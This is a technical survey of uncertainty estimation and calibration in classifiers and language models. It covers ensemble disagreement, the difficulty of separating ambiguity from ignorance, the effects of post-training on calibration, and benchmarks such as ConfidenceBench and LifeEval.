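An ensemble is a set of models that answer the same question. Researchers often treat disagreement among them as the epistemic part of uncertainty, reasoning that models differ where the training data left the answer uncertain. Disagreement is usually measured by mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged output minus the average entropy of the members' outputs. It can't exceed the entropy of the averaged output. So when a question has one right answer, strong disagreement means the averaged output has high entropy and can't give that answer much probability.

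When a question may have several valid answers, this reasoning fails. Here are two ensembles of two models each.

| Members' outputs | Averaged output | Mutual information | Epistemic part if the truth is 50/50 | Epistemic part if one answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 and 0/100 | 50/50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 50/50 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

Mutual information takes its highest possible value for one ensemble and its lowest for the other, but the epistemic uncertainty of the averaged output depends only on the truth. When members disagree, at least one of them doesn't match the truth, but their errors may cancel in the average, as they do in the upper row when the truth is 50/50. Agreement is even less informative, because models trained on similar data can share a gap in what they have learned.

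Training can also remove the disagreement among an ensemble's networks. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that ordinary training destroys this epistemic signal even when the incentives are correct. In *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues measured how far disagreement can understate the actual error. They used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs each labelled by more than 50 people, and trained networks to predict the share of people choosing each label. The variance among eight networks was 0.014, while the squared error of their average was 0.053. When they made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the central pixels, the error rose to 0.148 but the variance stayed at 0.014.

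### The MAQA* and AmbigQA* tests

The impossibility proof covers the worst case, so entropy could still be a useful guide on the questions people actually ask. To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took two existing collections of questions with several answers and used a language model to reword each question so that it asked for exactly one. They then searched English Wikipedia for passages containing both a keyword from the question and one of the valid answers, and had another language model check that each passage stated the fact. They treated the share of passages for each answer as its true probability. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, giving probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The resulting datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, contain 468 and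 2,553 questions.

They tested the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Four methods used the models' outputs: semantic entropy, the probability of the most likely answer, SAR (a variant of entropy that gives more weight to the words that matter most for meaning), and iterative prompting (which checks whether suggesting an answer in the prompt changes the model's response). They also used two kinds of probe to predict epistemic uncertainty from internal activations. The ensemble measure was disagreement among the three models.

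The score is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimate also has the higher true epistemic uncertainty, so 0.5 is chance. The comparison set was TriviaQA, whose quiz questions are treated as having one answer each. The results are for the Gemma base model, with the ensemble of base models in the last row.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
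| Most likely answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| SAR | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Two-layer probe | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Across all six models, scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 on MAQA* and from 0.56 to 0.67 on AmbigQA*. Tomov and colleagues call these results near-random, which is accurate for MAQA* but slightly understates those on AmbigQA*. They attribute the higher scores there largely to the dataset's many questions with almost no ambiguity. Scores fell as ambiguity rose, and many methods ranked the most ambiguous questions in reverse order of epistemic uncertainty.

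As Gemma models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy became a better guide on TriviaQA, where its score rose from 0.78 to 0.93, and a worse one on MAQA*, where it fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often haven't learned any of the valid answers and give varied guesses, so their entropy still reflects ignorance. Larger models have learned more of the answers, and more of their entropy comes from the question's ambiguity. Assistant models posed another problem because, after post-training (the stage that turns a base model into an assistant), they gave the same answer nearly every time, even to questions with several valid answers.

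The main objection to these tests is that they treat Wikipedia counts as truth. Heat, fuel and oxygen are equally essential to a fire, however often Wikipedia mentions each. Tomov and colleagues argue that a model trained on unlimited text would reproduce the frequencies in that text, but acknowledge that nobody has shown this for the Wikipedia counts. Their measure also penalises a model heavily for leaving out valid answers. They assign a probability of 0.01 to any answer the model never produces. A model that always says "oxygen" would never be wrong, but its epistemic uncertainty would be about 2.2, as high as if it gave the right answer to a quiz question a probability of only 0.11.

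Tomov and colleagues checked that the counts were stable. Two other text collections, RedPajama and the Pile, gave similar distributions, and semantic entropy for the Gemma model scored between 0.53 and 0.55 on MAQA* with all three collections. When they allowed for random error in the counts, scores fell slightly further. These checks show that the counting is reliable, but they don't test whether frequency is the right target.

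An experiment that doesn't use the counts gives better evidence. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) marked an answer as correct if it matched any of the valid answers on a list. For example, they accepted both "dyslexia" and "anagram" for the question "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" Semantic entropy tracked the error rate closely on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones, so ambiguity also makes uncertainty a worse guide to plain error. The paper also cites an estimate that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, so the comparison set in the earlier tests contained some ambiguous questions too.

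### Why ambiguous distributions are harder to learn

This section has so far treated ambiguity and ignorance as independent, since a model might have learned an ambiguous distribution perfectly or not at all. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, argue that the two tend to occur together, because a distribution over many valid next tokens is harder to learn than one with a single valid token. "Ambiguity" here covers any context that can continue in several ways, not only a sentence with two readings. For example, "the cat sat on the" could continue with "mat", "floor" or "couch".

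Their theory concerns the last layer of a language model, which turns an embedding (a list of h numbers representing the context) into a score for each of the d tokens in the vocabulary. They assume each context has k equally likely next tokens and find four sources of difficulty.

**Capacity.** To store a context with k valid continuations, the layer has to link one embedding to k tokens. Every link adds interference to the predictions for other contexts. The number of contexts the layer can store is proportional to hd/k, so a context with ten valid continuations takes up about ten times as much capacity as a context with one.

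The layer needs embeddings with about 2k dimensions to represent every possible set of k tokens exactly, even if the rest of the network supplies ideal embeddings. It needs more dimensions when the embeddings are slightly imperfect, as they realistically are.

When a context has k valid tokens, each appears in 1/k of that context's examples, so early in training the divergence falls at a rate proportional to 1/k. Late in training, after time t, the remaining divergence is k(d − k)/(td), where d is the vocabulary size. With a large vocabulary this is roughly k/t, so a context with ten valid tokens has about ten times the remaining divergence of a context with one.

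A training example shows only one continuation from the distribution, so each update favours that token over the other valid ones. This sampling noise leaves an extra divergence proportional to (k − 1)/(4k), where k is the number of valid tokens. At a learning rate of 1, the extra divergence is zero for one valid token and 0.125 for two, and it approaches 0.25 as k grows.

Part of the difficulty would remain for any learner. A learner needs about 29 examples on average to see all ten continuations of a context where each is equally likely, but only one example when the context has a single continuation.

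Zucchet and colleagues tested the theory on artificial text for which they knew the true next-word distributions. They counted which words follow each pair of words in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, using a vocabulary of 2,000 words. From these counts they generated about 100 million words of text, in which each word depended only on the two before it, and trained a small transformer with 4 million parameters on it. Among word pairs that appeared equally often in training, the model's predictions diverged further from the true distribution when more next words were possible. The model consistently gave probability to words that never follow the pair, so its output had more entropy than the true distribution.

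Larger embeddings and training on the full distribution instead of single samples both helped mainly on the ambiguous pairs. Neither made much difference to pairs with one possible continuation, as the theory predicts. The results did not support the prediction about early training, since longer training helped similarly at all levels of ambiguity. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that even their shortest run was already past the early phase.

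If the same holds for large models, high entropy on an ambiguous input will often come from probability spread over both valid alternatives and invalid ones that the model hasn't learned to exclude. The share of probability on each can't be determined from the entropy alone. Assuming that models always spread probability too widely wouldn't solve this, because the assistant models in the MAQA* tests spread it too little.

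The true distributions behind natural text are unknown, so Zucchet and colleagues used the predictions of the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open language model, in their place. They measured how far the 1-billion-parameter version diverged from these predictions on 100,000 passages, and estimated how common each context was from the number of similar embeddings. Again, among contexts of similar frequency, the smaller model diverged more where the larger one had higher entropy, with correlations of up to about 0.61 on logarithmic scales.

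This is weaker evidence than the test on artificial text. Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that the 13-billion-parameter model is far from the true distribution. When it spreads its probability widely, the text may be ambiguous or the model may be ignorant, and by the non-identifiability result, we can't tell which from its output. The two models also come from the same family, so errors they share don't count as divergence. The frequency estimate is also rough. On the artificial text, its rank correlation with the true frequency was 0.92 with contexts weighted by frequency, but only 0.24 with all contexts weighted equally.

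The pattern has exceptions. The two OLMo-2 models agreed closely on many rare contexts, often because the passage repeated itself and the models could copy the next word from earlier in the text.

### Methods that use extra information

The impossibility proof applies to scores calculated from a single output distribution. To avoid this limit, a method needs an observation that differs depending on whether the input is ambiguous or the model is ignorant.

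Collecting more than one independent label per input makes it possible to separate ambiguity from ignorance. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, consider a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast, and gives many scans a probability of 50%. Either all of these scans are ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, but the model can't tell them apart. With one doctor's label per scan, half the labels are yes in both situations, so the model is calibrated in both. With two doctors labeling each scan independently, they disagree on half the scans if the scans are ambiguous, and on none if each scan has a clear answer.

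Johnson and colleagues built a training method on the same idea. They train a model to predict two people's answers to the same input, and let it see one answer before predicting the other. If the model has already learned the true distribution, seeing the first answer doesn't improve its prediction of the second. Its squared error on answer y is therefore

(probability of y) × (probability of y after seeing y − probability of y).

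For the ambiguous X-rays, this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the clear ones, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, which is correct because the true probabilities of 0 and 1 are both 0.5 away from the model's. On the CIFAR-10H photographs, the best version of this method predicted an error of 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. On the harder task, it predicted 0.153, and the actual error was 0.150. The ensemble's variance on that task had stayed at 0.014.

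This error is the grouping loss of the previous section, applied to probabilities of labels. A second outcome for each input makes it possible to estimate the average error, rather than only a lower bound on it. The estimate still applies to all the inputs that get the same prediction, not to any single one. The second outcome must come from the real world, because two samples from the model are both draws from p. Some events, such as a patient's illness, have only one outcome, as Ahdritz and colleagues note.

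Another approach uses a list of what the question might mean. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that Hou and colleagues introduced in 2024. For the question "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", a strong language model writes clarified versions, such as one about teams and one about players. The model under study then answers each version several times. If it always names the Yankees for the team version and Yogi Berra for the player version, the answers vary only between versions, and the method counts that variation as aleatoric. It counts variation among answers to the same version as epistemic. This reverses the usual reading of an ensemble, which treats disagreement between members as epistemic.

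Walha and colleagues also replaced Hou's answer clusters with a continuous measure of how similar the answers are in meaning. They tested how well the aleatoric score separated ambiguous from unambiguous inputs.

| AUROC for detecting ambiguity | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 Maverick | AmbigInst, Phi-4 | AmbigInst, Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
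| Hou and colleagues' method | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Walha and colleagues' method | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The clarifications helped much more on AmbigInst, a synthetic set of ambiguous instructions, than on the real questions of AmbigQA. The method also depends on the other model listing every reading, and it can't handle questions that have several valid answers under a single reading. For example, "Name a city in France" needs no clarification, so the method would count variation in the cities the model names as ignorance. Tomov and colleagues chose to study this kind of ambiguity, which rewording can't remove.

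A third possibility is to use the model's internal activations, which the impossibility proof doesn't cover because two inputs can produce the same output through different activations. In the MAQA* tests, however, probes trained to predict epistemic uncertainty did little better than the output scores. Staliūnaitė and colleagues probed for ambiguity itself and had more success on AmbigQA, where probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73 and no output score exceeded 0.55. On two other question sets, the probes scored between 0.49 and 0.60, no better overall than the output scores. Even so, adding ambiguity labels to an error predictor's inputs improved its predictions, whether the labels came from the datasets or from a trained classifier.

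Access to a model's internals isn't enough by itself. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty from gradients, which measure how small changes to the model's parameters would change its output. The estimate predicted whether answers were correct with an AUROC of only 0.52 on TriviaQA and 0.55 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

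*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) adds information during training instead. Two separate parts of its network take the internal representation of a small language model as input. One learns to predict the model's errors, and the other learns to predict ambiguity from labels that record how answers are distributed. When the MAQA* questions were grouped by ambiguity, semantic entropy's AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.74 in the least ambiguous group to 0.52 in the most ambiguous, while the AUROC of the paper's epistemic score fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The ambiguity labels for these questions came from the Wikipedia counts, so the objections to those counts apply here too.

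Mukherjee and colleagues also present the low correlation between their ambiguity and ignorance scores as a success. It was 0.05 to 0.08 across five datasets, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods. But their training penalized correlation, and without the penalty the correlation on one dataset was 0.12 to 0.23. A correlation near zero also may not be the right target. If ambiguous inputs are harder to learn, as Zucchet and colleagues found, then accurate scores should be correlated, and a penalty that removes the correlation could make both less accurate.

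## Measurements: how well calibrated classifiers and language models are

To measure calibration, researchers need only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer. They can compute AUROC from the same data, but many studies report only ECE, which can't show whether the low-confidence answers are the wrong ones.

### Image classifiers since 2017

In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016. They tested both networks on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with 10 classes.

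| Network and test set | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 15.57% | 3.02% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 6.21% | 4.60% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 44.92% | 4.85% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 27.83% | 16.53% |

The newer network made far fewer errors but was worse calibrated, mostly because it was overconfident. Guo and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence comes from training, because a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still reduce its loss by raising its confidence, and larger networks have more capacity to do so. During one training run, the test error rate fell from 29% to 27% while the test log loss got worse. ECE also rose with depth and width, and with weaker penalties on large parameters, though Guo and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation.

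"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" did not measure discrimination. The nearest substitute is log loss after temperature scaling, which was 1.04 for the ResNet on CIFAR-100 and 1.66 for LeNet. Log loss also depends on accuracy, so it can't replace AUROC. But the ResNet's lower loss shows that the overconfident ResNet's outputs contained more information about the labels than the better-calibrated LeNet's.

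More recent networks are underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in three newer image classifiers, which it compared with three older ones on ImageNet. The newer ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling cut these ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021. The paper did not isolate the cause, which could be the architecture, the training data or the methods used to prevent overfitting. Pretraining on a larger image collection can't be the whole explanation, because the Vision Transformer had it too.

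In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, ranging from wildlife photographs to mammograms. Classifiers that started from a large pretrained model were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. This does not necessarily contradict the ImageNet results of Hekler and colleagues, who compared newer networks with older ones. The ImageNet pattern also did not carry over when Hekler and colleagues retrained their networks on four sets of medical images. There, ConvNeXt and ResNet were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers.

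Some pretrained models are fairly well calibrated on tasks they were never trained for. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 74.3% and an average ECE of 4.43% for a model that matches pictures to text descriptions, tested on ten image collections without further training. The ECE ranged widely, from 1.60% on a collection of common objects to 9.12% on satellite images.

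Both large studies report ECE and Brier scores but not AUROC, so they don't show how well newer classifiers rank their errors. The ECE figures don't show this either, since Rabanser and Papernot found that ECE can improve while the ranking doesn't.

### Corrupted images and images from other sources

Classifiers in use often receive images that differ systematically from their training data, which researchers call distribution shift. Hekler and colleagues tested classifiers under this shift using 19 kinds of image corruption, such as fog, blur and pixelation, each at five strengths. As the corruption got stronger, both older and newer networks made more errors, but ECE rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones.

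The reason is that accuracy falls faster than confidence. This widens the gap between them in an overconfident network and narrows it in an underconfident one. Suppose a network is right on 86% of clean photographs, with an average confidence of 77%. If fog lowers both figures to 70%, the gap disappears, although the network now makes more than twice as many errors. Its confidence may be no better than before at separating the photographs it misclassifies from the rest.

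The same thing happened on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected using ImageNet's original procedure. ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

Recalibrating on clean images can worsen calibration on corrupted ones. It raises the confidence of an underconfident network, so underconfidence no longer offsets the drop in accuracy. At the two strongest levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, another of the newer networks, by 0.018 and 0.034. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding simulated cloud to satellite images barely changed average calibration error, which went from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pretrained on satellite images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose ones. Passing the low-confidence images to someone else did not catch all the errors, because some had high confidence.

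Roschewitz and colleagues found a simple partial remedy, which was to add pictures of unrelated textures to the images used for recalibration, about one for every ten originals. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even for medical scans, but often worsened it on familiar images. Averaging three networks also helped, but adding the texture pictures then often made calibration worse.

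Shift can damage calibration and discrimination by different amounts. *CRS-Bench* (2026) corrupted medical images and measured the damage to each in 43 combinations of model and data. The two kinds of damage had a correlation of 0.63. On one set of skin images, two models still discriminated well while their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094. Discrimination here appears to mean how well the outputs rank diagnoses, which is related to, but different from, how well they rank right answers above wrong ones.

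### Language models before and after post-training

Research on language models often builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which introduced a method called P(True). The experimenter shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability the model assigns to the token "true". This gives one number for the whole answer, however many ways there are to phrase it. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites Kadavath et al. as evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, can "collapse" a model's probabilities onto a few answers and so harm calibration.

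In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of post-training on calibration from that of the chat format, which divides a conversation into user and assistant messages. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and read the probability each model assigned to each answer letter. They tested the base version of each model, and the assistant version with and without the chat format. ECE here covers all four options of each question, not just the chosen one.

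| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant with chat format | ECE, base | ECE, assistant without chat format | ECE, assistant with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
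| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training added 0.131 to ECE and the chat format added another 0.027. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found a larger effect on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In seven Gemma and Qwen models, post-training changed accuracy by at most three percentage points but raised ECE from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66.

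*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) traces the harm to calibration to the training objective. Next-word prediction and post-training that imitates example answers both use log loss, which is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, doesn't have this property. The paper compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral. The base version and the one post-trained only on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but the one that also went through preference optimisation was clearly miscalibrated.

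By contrast, a large study by Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, found that post-training lowered ECE and raised AUROC in Qwen3 models of all sizes. The results probably conflict because the studies measured confidence differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read the probability of an answer letter immediately, whereas Tao and colleagues asked for brief reasoning first and averaged over all the tokens in the response. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models are calibrated when they answer mathematics questions immediately but become underconfident when they reason first. Base models are also less likely than post-trained ones to follow an instruction to state their confidence.

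The evidence that post-training harms calibration is strong for the probabilities of immediate answers and weaker for other measures of confidence. Most of this evidence concerns expected calibration error (ECE). A post-trained model can be far too confident overall and still give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones.

### Higher confidence in the model's "own" answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that assistant models are overconfident partly because they are judging their own answers. They showed each model a question with one of its four options as the answer, placed either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They then asked for the model's confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". They repeated the test on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.2.

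The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when the answer appeared in the assistant's message.

| Method | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.158 | +0.098 | +0.076 | +0.077 |
| Percentage | +0.181 | +0.179 | +0.112 | +0.087 |
| Phrase | +0.268 | +0.261 | +0.222 | +0.113 |

Only one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Across methods, the average total ranged from 135% to 243% when the answers were in the user's message, and from 198% to 315% when they were in the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this higher confidence in the assistant's answers an ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead. Confidence was also higher for the assistant's answers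 on school mathematics, common misconceptions and questions without listed options.

In the multiple-choice test, the experimenters inserted every option in turn as the model's "own" answer, so three quarters of these answers were wrong, and many were ones the model would not have chosen. The percentage prompt also used the words "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, which could account for part of the difference in results.

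Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how likely that answer is to be right. This lowers overconfidence without retraining, but they do not report AUROC and generally saw no clear separation between the model's confidence in right and wrong answers. If confidence is too high for both, lowering it can improve ECE without making errors easier to find.

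### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Tao and colleagues measured ECE and AUROC in 80 language models on MMLU-Pro. They compared token probabilities, stated percentages and hedging words such as "probably", which a separate language model converted into a score. Hedging did best on average, by roughly 10% on both measures. When confidence was scored from hedging, a model's calibration (ECE) was nearly unrelated to its discrimination (AUROC).

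High accuracy did not predict a good score on either measure. GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate models but scored poorly. The largest Qwen3 model, in its reasoning mode, had some of the best scores with an accuracy of only 67%. AUROC was over 10% higher on subjects such as mathematics and physics than on law and history.

Small models often did not follow the instructions, and the judging model tended to give such responses hedging scores that indicated high uncertainty. Many of these responses were also wrong, so the scores inflated AUROC even though the small models had not expressed any doubt.

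Neither stated confidence nor token probability is consistently better calibrated. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) tested models that take both images and text. Where the small open model InternVL2.5-4B had enough knowledge of the subject, its ECE was 0.88% for token probabilities and 7.64% for stated confidence. GPT-4o-mini's ECE for token probabilities reached 43.66% and 49.43% on two tests, while its ECE for stated confidence stayed below 20%.

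### Frontier models in 2026

Developers rarely publish calibration results for their newest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included them and showed how post-training affected calibration.

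Outside researchers have filled part of the gap. In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and state a probability for each answer. The questions covered mathematics, spatial reasoning, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A volunteer with internet access answered the same questions, with one minute for each.

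| Solver | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Random guessing at 25% confidence | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their true chance of being right. Within each generation, the larger model of a family scored better, but newer models did not always score better than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest, had the worst score.

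The Brier score combines accuracy, calibration and discrimination, so two solvers with different abilities can get the same score. A solver that always stated its overall accuracy, a, as its confidence would be calibrated but have no discrimination, and its Brier score would be a(1 − a). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was 82.7% accurate, a(1 − a) is 0.143, and its actual score was 28% lower. For the volunteer, who was 70.5% accurate, it is 0.208, and the actual score was about half that. The volunteer's confidence was therefore a better guide to which answers were wrong, although the two Brier scores are almost the same.

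*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (October 2026) tested several models on examination questions and case descriptions. Microsoft-Decision-1 was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.331, but its AUROC, a direct measure of discrimination, was 0.811. Its probabilities would mislead a doctor who took them literally, but they would still help the doctor choose which answers to check first. Another model, Jev, made 26 errors across the Spanish and English examination questions, and gave 22 of them a probability below 0.9. The other four had probabilities between 0.90 and 0.96, so a rule of checking everything below 0.9 would have missed them.

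Developers more often report how often a model abstains, or declines to answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. The newer model gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. One would expect these results if it only had a lower confidence threshold for answering, so they aren't evidence that it is better or worse at discriminating between its right and wrong answers.

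Abstention rates also depend on which questions are counted. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, but 15th on a measure of how often models answer wrongly instead of declining. Both rankings can hold because the second leaves out the questions a model gets right. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10, while another gets 40 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 40. The first is more accurate, but it answers wrongly on 30 of the 40 questions it doesn't get right, compared with 20 of 60 for the second.

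### Opposite errors on easy and hard questions

A model can have a low ECE even if it is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. The earlier model that always reported 0.75 had an ECE of zero, although it was underconfident on the questions it got right 95% of the time and overconfident on those it got right 55% of the time.

ConfidenceBench found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and on the wording of books, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. Several stronger models were also underconfident on the unknowable questions. They gave their guesses 25% confidence but were right far more often than that.

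The mix of questions affects AUROC too. For example, a hypothetical model might assign 0.9 confidence to every easy question and get 95% of them right, and assign 0.7 to every hard question and get 50% of them right.

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% easy, 10% hard | 0.905 | 0.065 | 0.74 |
| 50% easy, 50% hard | 0.725 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| Only easy, or only hard | 0.95 or 0.50 | 0.05 or 0.20 | 0.50 |

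The model behaves the same way in every row, but its calibration looks worse and its discrimination looks better when the test has more hard questions. All of its discrimination comes from the difference between the two kinds of question. Among questions of the same kind, its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

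## Experiments that change difficulty or ambiguity on purpose

Most of the measurements so far compare different questions. A model may be less confident about law than about physics because law is harder, because its questions are longer, or because fewer of them have a single answer. An experiment can separate these causes by changing only one property of a question. If the model's confidence then changes, that property caused it. If accuracy falls but confidence stays the same, the model's uncertainty does not reflect the added difficulty.

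### Life expectancy questions with known odds

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied questions about life expectancy. In a typical question from their test, LifeEval, an American man has lived to at least 25, and the model guesses the age at which he will die and states how likely the guess is to be within five years of the truth. Only the sex, the minimum age and the margin (1, 5, 10 or 20 years) vary between questions.

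The true chance of success comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration:

1. The tables give qᵢ, the probability that a person who has reached age i dies at that age.
2. The chance of living from age a to age i is the product of (1 − qⱼ) for every age j from a to i − 1.
3. Multiplying this by qᵢ gives the chance of dying at age i.
4. Adding up these chances for every age within the margin gives the chance that the guess succeeds.

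A margin of one year covers three ages at death, and one of 20 years covers 41. Michael and colleagues define the difficulty of a question as one minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct. On average, the best possible guesses would be correct 56.8% of the time. The test compares confidence with this known probability instead of with whether a single guess was right, so lucky and unlucky guesses don't add noise to the result.

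They preregistered the study, publishing their plan before collecting the data, and tested 11 models. At the one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. At the 20-year margin, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Increasing the margin therefore raised confidence, but not by enough. Confidence rose by 46.3 points while the true chance rose by 82.4, or about 0.56 points of confidence for each point of true chance. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

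The models vary widely around the average. The last column below shows how much overconfidence rises as difficulty goes from 0 to 1. For a model that guesses about as well as possible, a value of 0 in this column means confidence falls at the same rate as the chance of success, and a value of 1 means confidence doesn't change with difficulty.

| Model | Type | True chance | Confidence | ECE | Rise in overconfidence |
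|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

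All seven models were about equally accurate, but they differed in how well their confidence reflected whether their guesses were right. Claude Haiku 3's average confidence stayed near 80% at every level of difficulty. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is almost exactly the gap between its average confidence (79.8%) and its accuracy (53.0%), as it would be for a model that always reported the same confidence.

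The correlation between confidence and the true chance averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six chat models. This doesn't prove that reasoning causes the difference, because the groups also differ in age and size. Michael and colleagues also sorted the models by how their makers market them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they count as a chat model, behaves like a reasoning model.

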